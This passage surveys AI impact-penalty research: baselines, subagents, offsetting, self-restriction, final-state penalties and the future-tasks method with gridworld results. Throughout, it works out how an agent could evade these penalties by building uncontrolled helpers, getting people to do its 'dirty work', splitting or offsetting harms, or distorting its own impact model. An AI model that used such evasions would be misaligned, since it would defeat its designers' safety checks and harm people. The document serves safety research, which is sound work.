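Armstrong objected that this would require a way to identify subagents in general, which he thought was probably impossible. Krakovna answered that the designers would only have to recognise the starting state.

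He also argued that penalizing the agent for building a helper isn't enough. To deter the agent, that penalty has to be larger than the one for doing the task safely, and it applies only once. An intelligent helper could also control the other rewards much more finely than an ordinary action could, keeping the deviation small. Doing nothing forever would still carry a lower penalty, but designers want the agent to act and will set the penalty's weight low enough that it does.

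Suppose a task has a reward of 50. Doing it safely takes 40 steps with a deviation of 0.5 each, or 20 in total, while building a helper causes a single deviation of 12. With a penalty weight of β, the safe plan scores 50 − 20β and the helper plan scores 50 − 12β. The safe plan scores lower at every β above zero, so a cautious designer who starts with a high β and lowers it will see the agent do nothing until β falls below about 4.2, and then build the helper.

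Armstrong also replied that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an initial inaction baseline that begins when the agent creates the helper. On that step, the penalty compares a forecast of everything the helper will do with a forecast in which the agent never created it. Afterwards the agent stands still and incurs no further penalty.

Krakovna agreed, and added that an agent can benefit from this switch when the stepwise baseline repeatedly penalizes it for ordinary actions. In the earlier winding-road example, a careful driver built up a penalty of 420 by preventing a crash at every bend. An agent that builds a robot driver in the garage would be penalized only for the difference between a car that arrives safely and one that never left.

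The switch can also bring back offsetting. Suppose the agent from the Vase gridworld builds a helper that will lift the vase off the belt, and the agent receives a reward of 50 when the vase comes off. Without the helper, the vase would break three steps later. The rollout discount is 0.9, β is 10, and the measure checks only whether the vase is whole. If the helper leaves the vase safe, the deviation is 0.9³ = 0.73 and the agent ends with 42.7. If the helper instead puts the vase back so that it breaks on the seventh step, the deviation is 0.9³ − 0.9⁷ = 0.25 and the agent ends with 47.5. The agent therefore has a reason to build a helper that will break the vase, even though it would have no reason under this baseline to break the vase if it did the job itself.

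In his final reply, Armstrong said that rollouts don't fix the problem, and he gave a fuller account in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). He imagined a helper programmed to preserve the agent's abilities as long as the agent behaves as it does in the forecasts, so the forecasts show no deviation. As soon as the agent behaves differently, the helper is free to do anything.

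The trick requires the agent to behave differently from the forecast without being penalized for it. In an earlier version, the agent signalled by spinning on the spot. A reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that the agent would be penalized for spinning, because the helper acts without restraint in the forecast after a spin and does nothing in the forecast after standing still. Armstrong corrected the post and accepted that ordinary inaction rollouts never leave the helper completely free. The trick still works if the baseline uses the null action and the forecasts use some other default policy. A designer who wants a better default than doing nothing therefore has to use it in both the baseline and the forecasts.

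### Gaining power and losing it

Even if rollouts work as Krakovna intended, the helper has to get past only an initial inaction baseline. Whether it succeeds depends on the deviation measure. Some measures compare facts about the world, such as the GDPs and circus ticket prices in Armstrong's first proposal. The baseline is a world where the agent never built anything, so these measures count any change the helper makes as if the agent had made it.

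Relative reachability and attainable utility compare only what the agent itself could do, not what the helper could do. Armstrong illustrates this with another gridworld, where a robot starts eight steps from the red button and can walk to it. A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine steps but passes close to the red one. A winding corridor takes 28 steps and never comes closer to the red button than the starting point is.

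Suppose pressing the red button is worth 1, and that value falls by 10% for each step needed to reach it. The robot can attain 0.9⁸ = 0.43 from the start and 0.9 from the square next to the red button. If the measure counts gains, the robot is penalized for taking the short corridor, so with a high enough penalty weight it takes the winding one. A helper can take the short corridor instead. When the helper stands next to the red button, the robot is still eight steps away and can attain only 0.43, so it receives no penalty.

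This works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed a shout of "go south!", the robot could get the red button pressed in one step, and its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The penalty therefore favours helpers that the agent can't command, which is undesirable in a safety measure.

Adding the helper's own abilities to the penalty would require defining a helper. Armstrong points out that the agent could instead roll a boulder down the short corridor and onto the blue button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south, and he sees no clear difference between a boulder that can't turn because of its momentum and a robot that can't turn because of its program.

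The penalty still limits what the helper can do. If the short corridor ran across the red button, the robot could earn the red-button reward just by waiting for the helper to step on it. The robot's attainable utility would climb towards 1 as the helper approached, and so would its penalty. But a rule against being able to press the red button now works only as a rule against pressing it, which is a serious weakness if the designers chose the rule to keep the agent from becoming powerful.

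Limits on losing ability are harder to get around. Suppose the robot is 15 steps from the red button and has to give the helper its own legs. Its attainable utility would fall from 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21 to 0, and it would be penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by building a helper that would go to the red button if told to, but then the two robots together can still reach the button.

The general argument is short. Let *V*′ be what the agent could attain in the baseline, *V*_A what it could attain given how it has programmed the helper, and *V*_pair what the two could attain if both tried. Two robots trying together can do at least as well, so *V*_pair ≥ *V*_A. It follows that

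*V*′ − *V*_pair ≤ *V*′ − *V*_A, but *V*_pair − *V*′ ≥ *V*_A − *V*′

Limiting the agent's losses therefore also limits the pair's losses, but limiting the agent's gains still lets the pair gain any amount.

If a measure counts both gains and losses, the agent must keep its ability close to the baseline. Armstrong compares this to carrying little cash but also a bank card, so you can always draw more. In the gridworld, the helper could promise to go to the red button on request but take exactly eight steps to reach it.

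He summarises the results roughly as follows:

| What the measure compares | Can a helper defeat the stepwise baseline? | Can a helper defeat the initial inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Yes | No |
| The agent's abilities, counting only losses | Yes | No |
| The agent's abilities, counting gains | Yes | Mostly |

Even when the agent has a helper, truncated relative reachability still preserves options, as intended, under the initial inaction baseline. Attainable utility is meant to keep the agent from gaining power, but the agent can mostly get around this by using a helper. Designers still need to count gains in the penalty to protect the off-switch.

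This argument rests on examples worked out on paper. An agent with hundreds of other rewards would have to build a helper that keeps each one near its baseline, and Armstrong says only that it could "probably" do so. He reasons that he found ways to satisfy the constraints in small cases, and that a powerful agent would have many more actions to choose from. The penalty for the helper also doesn't have to be zero, only lower than for any other useful plan.

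### Two agents that would each have replaced the other

An agent may not need to build a helper if a second agent already exists. Yudkowsky describes a case that Armstrong noticed first, in which two AIs share a task and either would take over the whole job if the other did nothing. In each AI's baseline, where it does nothing, the other AI does almost exactly the same work, so each finds that it has had almost no impact.

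Suppose the two AIs drain a lake of 100 units of water, each pumping out 50. If either had stayed idle, the other would have pumped out all 100. Each AI's deviation is therefore 0, although the lake is empty. This failure arises because each AI's null action leaves the other free to act. It also affects the initial inaction baseline and measures that compare only facts about the world. The designers could compare the result with a world in which both AIs did nothing, but they would have to know which agents to group together.

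Yudkowsky worries that a single agent might create this situation on purpose. During one task, it could build a backup that shares the work, so that together they do what the agent would have done alone. When the next task arrives, each can count on the other and consider its own impact minimal. The designers might let the agent account for the backup's effect on later tasks. But an agent that tries to reduce its impact across tasks might also steer its programmers towards giving it less impactful jobs, or build a machine to control the weather so that its later actions disturb the weather less.

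People can create backups by accident. Turner noted in 2018 that if a new AI does nothing, its developers will probably conclude that the design doesn't work and try another. If the agent forecasts this, its baseline may include a different AI doing the task, and therefore much of the impact the designers wanted to penalize.

### Acting through people

People can also do an agent's work for it. Suppose an agent persuades a builder to knock down a wall next week. Without rollouts, the stepwise penalty doesn't count the demolition or any other delayed effect. A rollout would include the demolition only if the agent's model could predict how the builder would respond.

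In 2018, before the gridworld experiments, Turner tried to leave people's decisions out of the penalty. If an agent moved a vase and a person then decided to break it, he didn't want the agent to count the breakage as its own effect, because that would give it a reason to interfere. But he saw that the agent could exploit this by getting people to do its "dirty work". He asked how a rule without human values could distinguish an agent that forces somebody to break a vase at gunpoint from one that does something harmless before somebody decides to break a vase.

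Krakovna thought the stepwise comparison would probably prevent offsetting but fail to prevent manipulation, while the initial inaction baseline would do the reverse. She wondered whether some combination could avoid the trade-off. Turner feared that penalizing the agent for people's reactions would lead it to suppress those reactions. Krakovna was not sure it would, because freezing people in place is itself a large effect. The penalty might instead lead the agent to avoid undue influence.

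### Paying to restrict its own later choices

Armstrong traces the trouble with helpers to a more general problem. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can reduce its penalty by limiting its future options. A robot could do this by building a helper and losing control of it, or by restricting itself.

In another of Armstrong's gridworlds, a robot starts seven steps from a red button and can reach a blue one in eight steps by passing within three steps of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps and leads up to 30 steps away from the red button. Armstrong supposes that the robot can also make itself unable to move south for a number of turns, as a free action. It needs to move south to reach the red button but not the blue one. The restriction changes the robot's attainable utility once, and the robot can then walk straight to the blue button without further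 penalty.

Suppose the blue button is worth 200, the red button is worth 100 for the purpose of the penalty, each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the restriction lasts 40 turns. Under the stepwise baseline, the plans are worth:

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight there | 86.1 | 50.1 | 36.0 |
| Take the detour | 1.6 | 87.2 | −85.6 |
| Block moves to the south, then walk straight there | 86.1 | 46.8 | 39.3 |

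The robot would give up as much as 3.3 in value to restrict itself, although it never intended to go south. Economists call an agent time-inconsistent if it would pay now to limit its later choices, and others can exploit such an agent by charging it for the restriction. Blocking moves to the south beats both other plans, as Armstrong says, only for some discounts. If each step counts 99% as much as the one before, walking straight there is worth about 177 and blocking first about 156.

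The initial inaction baseline gives the robot a similar incentive. In the baseline world, the robot stays seven steps from the red button, so it would gain from any easy way to restrict itself that kept the button at least seven steps away as it walked past. One commenter pointed out that self-restriction can be welcome, for instance if an agent becomes narrowly better at its task instead of more powerful in general.

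Later that year, Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concluded that the inconsistency arises because the penalty depends on the best the agent could do, not because the stepwise baseline resets at every step. If the penalty doesn't depend on the agent's possible actions, it is an ordinary reward based on the current state and perhaps the previous one, so the agent gains nothing by restricting itself. Replacing attainable utility with such a measure would remove the agent's incentive to restrict itself, but a helper could still defeat the stepwise baseline, because the proof that it can do so holds for every measure.

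Armstrong added that instead of deleting "go south" from its list of actions, a robot could put itself in a state where trying to go south does nothing, for instance by jamming a wheel. Formally, it still has all its actions and is time-consistent, but it behaves as before.

A reader of *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* replied that much depends on who calculates the penalty. The trick would fail if an outside system calculated the penalty as though the agent had never restricted itself. But if that system accepted the agent's claims about its restrictions, the agent could promise never to do anything with a high penalty, and the system would leave those actions out of its calculations.

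Rohin Shah added that a penalty like attainable utility normally gives the agent a reward that depends only on the state of the world, and that agents with such rewards are usually time-consistent. Armstrong's example is an exception because the robot's restriction affects the penalty but is not part of the modelled world. If the designers add the restriction to the model, so that each state records whether the robot can go south, the inconsistency disappears. But the robot's reward then depends on whether it has restricted itself, which Shah thought designers wouldn't want either.

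## Would scoring the whole plan close both gaps?

Several of the failures described so far depend on scoring an agent one action at a time. An agent can divide a large change into small ones because each piece is scored separately, and it can run a red light because the comparison no longer includes its earlier decision to accelerate. The natural remedy is to score the agent's whole plan by its final result.

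### A penalty that depends only on the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, built a penalty that works this way, which they call a distance-impact penalty. The agent still receives a charge at every step, but the charge covers only how much its distance from the baseline has changed since the step before. As Naiff and Goel write it, the charge is

γ · *d*ₜ₊₁ − *d*ₜ

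where *d*ₜ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline state at step *t*, and γ is the discount. An agent that moves the world away from the baseline pays for it, and an agent that moves the world back gets a refund. The following three steps leave out the discount:

| Step | Distance before | Distance after | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | −5 |
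| Total | | | 2 |

The total equals the final distance because each distance in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(*d*₁ − *d*₀) + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) + (*d*₃ − *d*₂) = *d*₃ − *d*₀

The agent starts at the baseline, so *d*₀ is 0. With a discount of 0.9, the three charges count for 3.6, 2.07 and −4.21, which add up to 1.46, or 0.9³ × 2. Griffin and colleagues prove that the size of their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. In their gridworld tests, the penalty prevented side effects and still let the agents complete their tasks.

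Under this penalty, an agent gains nothing by splitting a change into smaller steps. The next table compares scoring each step by itself with scoring the final distance, using the earlier example of a total deviation of 0.9 that the agent can cause in one step or in ten.

| Rule | One step | Ten steps, each scored by itself | Ten steps, final distance scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
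| Square of the deviation | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.81 |
| Only the part above 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Square root of the deviation | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 |

A designer could therefore square the distance, which penalizes trivial changes only lightly, without giving the agent a reason to work slowly. But the penalty works only as well as the distance measure it uses. If that measure is relative reachability, a robot that has walked to the control room of a dam counts as close to the baseline, because it could always have gone there.

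### The refund pays for offsetting

Suppose the penalty uses the initial inaction baseline, in which the vase falls off the conveyor belt and breaks. The agent earns 50 for lifting the vase, and a vase that differs from the one in the baseline counts as a distance of 1. Leaving the vase safe therefore incurs a penalty of β, for a total of 50 − β. If the agent puts the vase back and lets it break, there is no penalty and the agent keeps the full 50.

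The earlier condition for undoing a result was *c* < β*d*(*n* − *m*), where the agent saved a penalty on every step after the vase broke. Now it saves the penalty only once, so the condition is

*c* < β*d*

The incentive is weaker than before, and a small disincentive to putting the vase back may be enough to outweigh it. The incentive still grows with β and still doesn't depend on the task reward.

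Turner's one-line proof against offsetting after the fact relied on adding up absolute values, so no later action could reduce the total penalty. The distance-impact penalty uses signed changes, so later actions can reduce the total, which is what makes the intermediate steps cancel. This is sometimes useful, since it gives an agent that opened the front door a reason to close it, but it also reduces the agent's penalty for breaking the vase.

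A penalty on the final state can miss other harms. A warehouse robot could block a fire exit with crates all week and clear them away on Friday. If no fire broke out, the penalty would not count the week's danger. It would also miss the damage to a dropped vase if the episode ended before the vase hit the floor.

The discount causes another problem, at least in Naiff and Goel's version. The total penalty is γᵀ times the final distance, where *T* is the length of the episode. With γ at 0.99, a final distance of 10 counts as 8.2 after 20 steps, 3.7 after 100 and less than 0.1 after 500. An agent that can delay the end of the episode can therefore shrink its penalty almost to nothing. Curing cancer has no natural last step, so the designer would have to choose one.

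### Paying for a task that stays done

In 2020, Krakovna, writing as Vika, proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline, even though it rewards offsetting, and correcting for this in the task reward. The agent would earn its reward in every state where the task is complete. For the vase, she suggested a reward of 1 in each state where the vase is intact, or off the belt, and 0 otherwise.

In Krakovna's argument, the impact penalty exists because nobody can expect a task reward to list everything the agent should not do. But the results that people want are part of what the agent should do, so it seems reasonable to expect the reward to describe them. Because the penalty applies to every impact, the task reward already has to outweigh it for the impact that the task needs. She would have the reward do the same for results that need to last.

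This works on the vase, as the earlier example with 3 points per step showed. As the designer lowers β from a high value, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to rescuing the vase for good. The initial inaction baseline also gives the agent a reason to brake at the red light and to shut the front door, so it handles all three cases.

The correction does not combine well with a penalty on the final state alone. Suppose the episode has 20 steps, the agent earns 3 points on each of the 18 steps when the vase is safe, and a safe vase at the end carries a penalty of 10. Keeping the vase safe to the end earns 54 − 10 = 44 points. Breaking it on the last of those 18 steps loses only 3 points and avoids the penalty, for a total of 51. The agent therefore has an incentive to protect the vase for 17 steps and then break it.

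Krakovna suggests another way to score a whole plan, for a different reason. The stepwise baseline has the Markov property, meaning the agent can work out the baseline from the previous state alone, which suits standard learning algorithms. The initial inaction baseline lacks this property because the agent also has to know how much time has passed. Krakovna suggests computing a single penalty at the start of the episode by comparing a forecast of everything the agent plans to do with a forecast in which it does nothing. In the comments, she adds that the designer could pick a random number of steps, run both forecasts for that long, and compare the resulting states.

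Scoring at a random moment removes the reason to wait for the last step to break the vase. If each of the 20 steps is equally likely to be scored, the expected penalty for keeping the vase to the end is 10 × 18/20 = 9, and the plan is worth 45. Breaking it on the last step reduces the expected penalty to 8.5 but loses 3 in reward, so that plan is worth 42.5. The blocked fire exit would also count at most moments in the week. But the agent still needs a continuing reward to keep the vase. With a single reward of 50 for lifting it, keeping it is worth 41, while putting it back so that it differs on only 5 steps is worth 47.5.

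Scoring the plan in advance also demands more of the agent's model than an inaction rollout does, because the model has to predict the results of every action in the plan. Krakovna says this makes standard reinforcement learning harder to apply. Naiff and Goel see a more worrying problem in relying on the agent's own model. The agent can lower its penalty by changing the model so that it predicts little impact, whatever happens in the real world. They think the agent has a stronger incentive to do this than to tamper with its reward, because distorting the impact measure would also leave it freer to pursue its real goals. They knew of little research on this problem.

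### The cancer cure again

In the cancer example, the designer has to put the patients' survival into the task reward, because a reward for every year without cancer deaths would not protect people from being killed in other ways. Suppose the agent gets 3 points a year for each cured patient who is alive and loses 1 point a year for each living person who would not be alive in the baseline. It then gains a net 2 points a year from every surviving patient and has no reason to kill any of them.

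The cured patients go on to have children, most of whom were never born in the baseline because their parents died of cancer. Once there are 100 such children, the agent loses 100 points a year and gets no reward for them. It would score better with a cure that made patients infertile. Under this penalty, it would even gain by getting rid of children who had already been born, because they do not exist in the baseline.

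Raising the reward for each patient from 3 points to 300 does not help, because the reward covers only the patients. The designer could add a reward for each child, but the cure also changes who inherits houses, which hospitals stay open and how many people need pensions. A single condition describes the result people want for the vase, but with the cure they want an open-ended future. A reward that described all of that future would be the kind of list that the impact penalty was supposed to replace. Krakovna is right that wanted results are part of what the agent should do, but for large tasks they can be as hard to write down as the things it should not do.

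### Restarting the baseline at each reward

If a designer cannot use such a reward, Krakovna suggests resetting the baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. The new baseline would be how the world would develop from that point if the agent did nothing. She corrected a summary of her post that described the world as frozen at that point, because a frozen baseline would be a starting-state baseline and would bring back interference.

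On the conveyor belt, the comparison world restarts as soon as the agent has lifted the vase, so the vase in that world stays safe from then on. In the earlier example, putting the vase back saved the agent 13 points because the vase was then broken in both worlds for 13 steps. After a restart, it would be broken for those 13 steps only in the agent's world, so putting it back would lose the agent 13 points.

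This also handles the children of cured patients better than a continuing reward does. If the agent gets its reward when the cure comes into use, the new comparison world contains the cure, so the children are born there too. After that, the agent has no reason to prevent their births.

Restarting the comparison removes the agent's reason to offset the cure afterwards, but the agent may still have a reason to build the offsetting into the cure. Krakovna notes that the agent needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end, because otherwise it could set up a delayed harm just before the comparison world is reset to match the real one. For the cure, those rollouts compare a future in which the patients live and have children with one in which they die. The agent is penalized once for every child it expects, so a cure that causes infertility still scores better.

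Krakovna's proposal assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer has not added small intermediate rewards to guide the agent. An agent that received a reward on every step would restart its baseline on every step, which is the same as using the stepwise inaction baseline. That baseline's weaknesses would return as rewards became more frequent. If a reward arrives while a car is rolling towards a pedestrian, the new baseline includes the collision, so braking afterwards no longer reduces the penalty.

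Frequent restarts can also let an agent avoid the penalty again by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose a forestry robot earns a reward for each plot it clears, and its penalty counts only the part of a deviation above 0.1. Clearing one plot is a deviation of 0.09, so the robot can clear ten plots without any penalty. Clearing all ten for a single reward would have brought a penalty of 0.8. The robot's safety then depends on whether its owner rewards it for each plot or for the whole job.

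### A baseline in which the task has succeeded

A designer might instead use the wanted future as the baseline. The post *low impact versus low side effects* considers a baseline of one or more worlds with no cancer and no terrible side effects. Patients survive and have children in those worlds, so the agent has no reason to cancel either outcome.

The agent can always match a baseline in which it does nothing, but it may be unable to get close to a world that people have imagined. It then has to trade off different ways of falling short. The post gives the example of an AI that takes control of every human brain because this is the easiest way to bring the world nearer to the baseline. Doing so moves a few variables away from the baseline but brings many others closer. People would have to state how much each difference matters, and a mistake in any one of those weights could decide which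 world they get.

### Preserving the ability to do other tasks

In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive the penalty from a simpler idea. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. An agent that breaks a vase while crossing the room can no longer put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for being able to carry out future tasks, and this reward falls when the agent causes damage.

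Each future task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. The value of a task is the reachability of its target, which is γᴺ on average if the agent needs *N* steps to get there. The extra reward is

β · *D*(*s*) · (average of these values over all tasks)

*D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise. This treats γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step, so a future task could begin at any time.

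By itself, this reward leads to interference. If a person eats a dish of sushi, no later task can use it, so the agent gains by taking the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning of the episode. When a future task is drawn, both agents head for the target, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have arrived. The value becomes the average of γ to the power max(*N*, *N*′), where *N*′ is the number of steps the second agent takes. If the second agent cannot reach the target, the real agent gets no reward for that task, so taking the sushi away brings no benefit. They prove that in a deterministic environment the modified reward removes the incentive to interfere and gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

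The second agent solves the sushi problem at the expense of the rescued vase. Take a world with two possible targets, a whole vase and a broken one, and suppose the agent would need five steps to put the vase back and let it break. With γ at 0.99, the average values are:

| | Vase left safe | Vase put back and broken | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second agent | 0.975 | 0.5 | leaving it safe |
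| Second agent idle since the start | 0.475 | 0.5 | breaking it |

In the first row, a whole vase has value because some future task may need it. In the second, the idle agent is left with a broken vase that nobody can mend, so the whole vase has no value and only puts the broken state five steps further away. If distance did not matter, the two plans in the second row would tie, which fits the earlier finding by Krakovna and colleagues that undiscounted, truncated relative reachability left the rescued vase alone. But the future-tasks method cannot just drop the discount, because the discount represents the chance that the current task continues.

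The method can run the baseline policy from the start of the episode (the initial mode) or only from the previous state (the stepwise mode). The paper recommends the initial mode because of the open front door. Krakovna relies on a continuing task reward to protect the vase.

### What the experiments found

The paper tested the initial mode in five gridworlds. Sushi and Box also appeared in the earlier experiments. Vase has no conveyor belt this time, and the vase stands on the shortest route to the goal. The other two are versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In these, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes where it can never retrieve them.

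For comparison, some agents had no extra reward, and others had one for being able to return to the starting state. The exact method ran out of memory in the bigger Sokoban world. A second version used a neural network to estimate how easily the agent could get from one state to another. The table gives the average number of times per episode that each agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

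| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no second agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, second agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, no second agent, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, second agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

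An agent penalized only for losing the ability to return to its starting state stops avoiding side effects when the task makes returning impossible. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so trapping the boxes adds no further penalty. The exact future-tasks agent with the imaginary second agent avoided every failure. The network version was less reliable and still caused about one side effect per episode in the largest world.

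The researchers also chose β with a method that a designer could use without a hidden performance score. They tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still completed its task. To count as completing it, agents using the exact method had to earn the full task reward, and those using the network had to earn at least 90% of it.

None of these tasks rewards the agent for preventing something that would otherwise happen, so a successful agent has nothing worth undoing. The results support the claim that the method avoids side effects and interference, but they don't show whether it prevents offsetting. They also don't test splitting. The Sokoban agents can do damage one box at a time, but each trapped box is a separate, permanent loss, and the experiments didn't give the agents a way to make each loss look smaller.

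Turner (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, gives a different reason for preserving future tasks. He models an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and learns it only later. The best policy for this agent balances current reward against the ability to achieve a range of future tasks. Tests in two gridworlds supported this formulation. An agent that reasoned this way would keep the rescued vase because its true objective might involve one, and it might also keep the sushi for the same reason.

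### The nearest plan that a repair leaves open

Each repair in this section fixes one problem but leaves another. Scoring the final state stops the agent from splitting a large harm into small permitted steps, but still rewards it when the vase ends up broken. A continuing reward protects the vase but not the patients' children. Restarting the baseline protects the children from later interference, but not from a cure designed to prevent their birth.

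Yudkowsky's general argument predicts this. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose best plan is *X*. Its designers dislike *X* and add a penalty *P* that they think covers it. The AI may well then choose *X*′, the plan most like *X* that does not trigger *P*. An AI built to produce happiness might give everyone heroin, and if its designers forbid heroin, it is likely to find another drug or trick with much the same effect. The infertile patients are a similar case. The agent's earlier plan was to kill each patient on the day the cancer would have. A reward for living patients rules that out, so the next plan removes only people the reward doesn't cover.

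The argument has three preconditions. The AI must be searching for plans that lead to some result, so that whatever made *X* attractive also makes its neighbours attractive. The domain must be too rich for the designers to check all those neighbours. And the AI must lack a complete account of what people value, since otherwise a single instruction to avoid bad plans would be enough. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can list the other eight and confirm that none of them is equivalent to the centre. A gridworld is nearly as easy to check, so a penalty that passes every test in one has been tested only against neighbours that its designers could have listed.

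An impact penalty was meant to avoid this argument by covering change in general rather than a list of forbidden acts, and to some extent it does. But every version needs a baseline, a deviation measure and a rule for adding up the steps, and each of these has limits that a search can find. Arbital concludes that an AI should choose only from strategies that people have approved, rather than from every conceivable plan except the forbidden ones. That is safer against surprising new plans, but an agent can still pulp a library by combining two approved steps.

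*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* offers a more hopeful reply. People could show an AI many examples of repairs and have it work out quite different restrictions by itself, such as not imprisoning small children. The post leaves open whether people can supply enough examples, and whether the AI would simply learn to manipulate them. A commenter answers with the real case of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, when the rules changed to stop it, Eurisko found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

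### Limiting power instead of side effects

Turner responds by aiming to stop an AI from seizing power, the narrower goal he named in the comments on Krakovna's post. He thinks that without this, preventing ordinary damage from a superhuman agent is hopeless. He expects a clean solution to work without a list of the effects people care about, because it would only need to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself.

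This reply is strong if disasters require far more power than useful work does. Suppose a useful plan earns a reward of 50 and requires 1 unit of power, while a disastrous plan earns 80 and requires 10. The agent chooses the useful plan when the penalty per unit of power is between about 3.3 and 50. A designer who starts with a high penalty and gradually lowers it will reach the useful plan long before the disastrous one, without needing to know what the disaster would be. But if the disastrous plan requires only 1.5 units, the agent never chooses the useful plan, because it does nothing while the penalty is above about 53 and switches to the disastrous plan as soon as the penalty falls below that.

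An agent can also get around a penalty on power by handing power to a helper that it does not control, or by persuading a person to act for it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent that does become powerful can defeat a measure based on reachability, because it has enough actions available to change the world drastically while keeping all its own options.

Koen Holtman doubted that one agent's power was the right thing to measure. He thought power-seeking leads to catastrophe mainly when at least two power-seeking parties with different goals share an environment, and that researchers therefore need models with at least two players. Those models might contain quantities that appear in neither player's reward, such as how much control one has over the other. Turner replied that the simplest workable design should not have to track anyone else's power, though he had begun to study power-seeking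 among several players himself.

When Krakovna introduced relative reachability in an article for the Future of Life Institute (2018), she wrote that it might not include everything people would want from a measure of side effects. People care about some changes that leave every future option open, such as the copying of private medical records. She thought designers might be able to add such concerns to the measure, but warned that adding more of them might make it harder to keep the agent from offsetting, which she then called "overcompensating".
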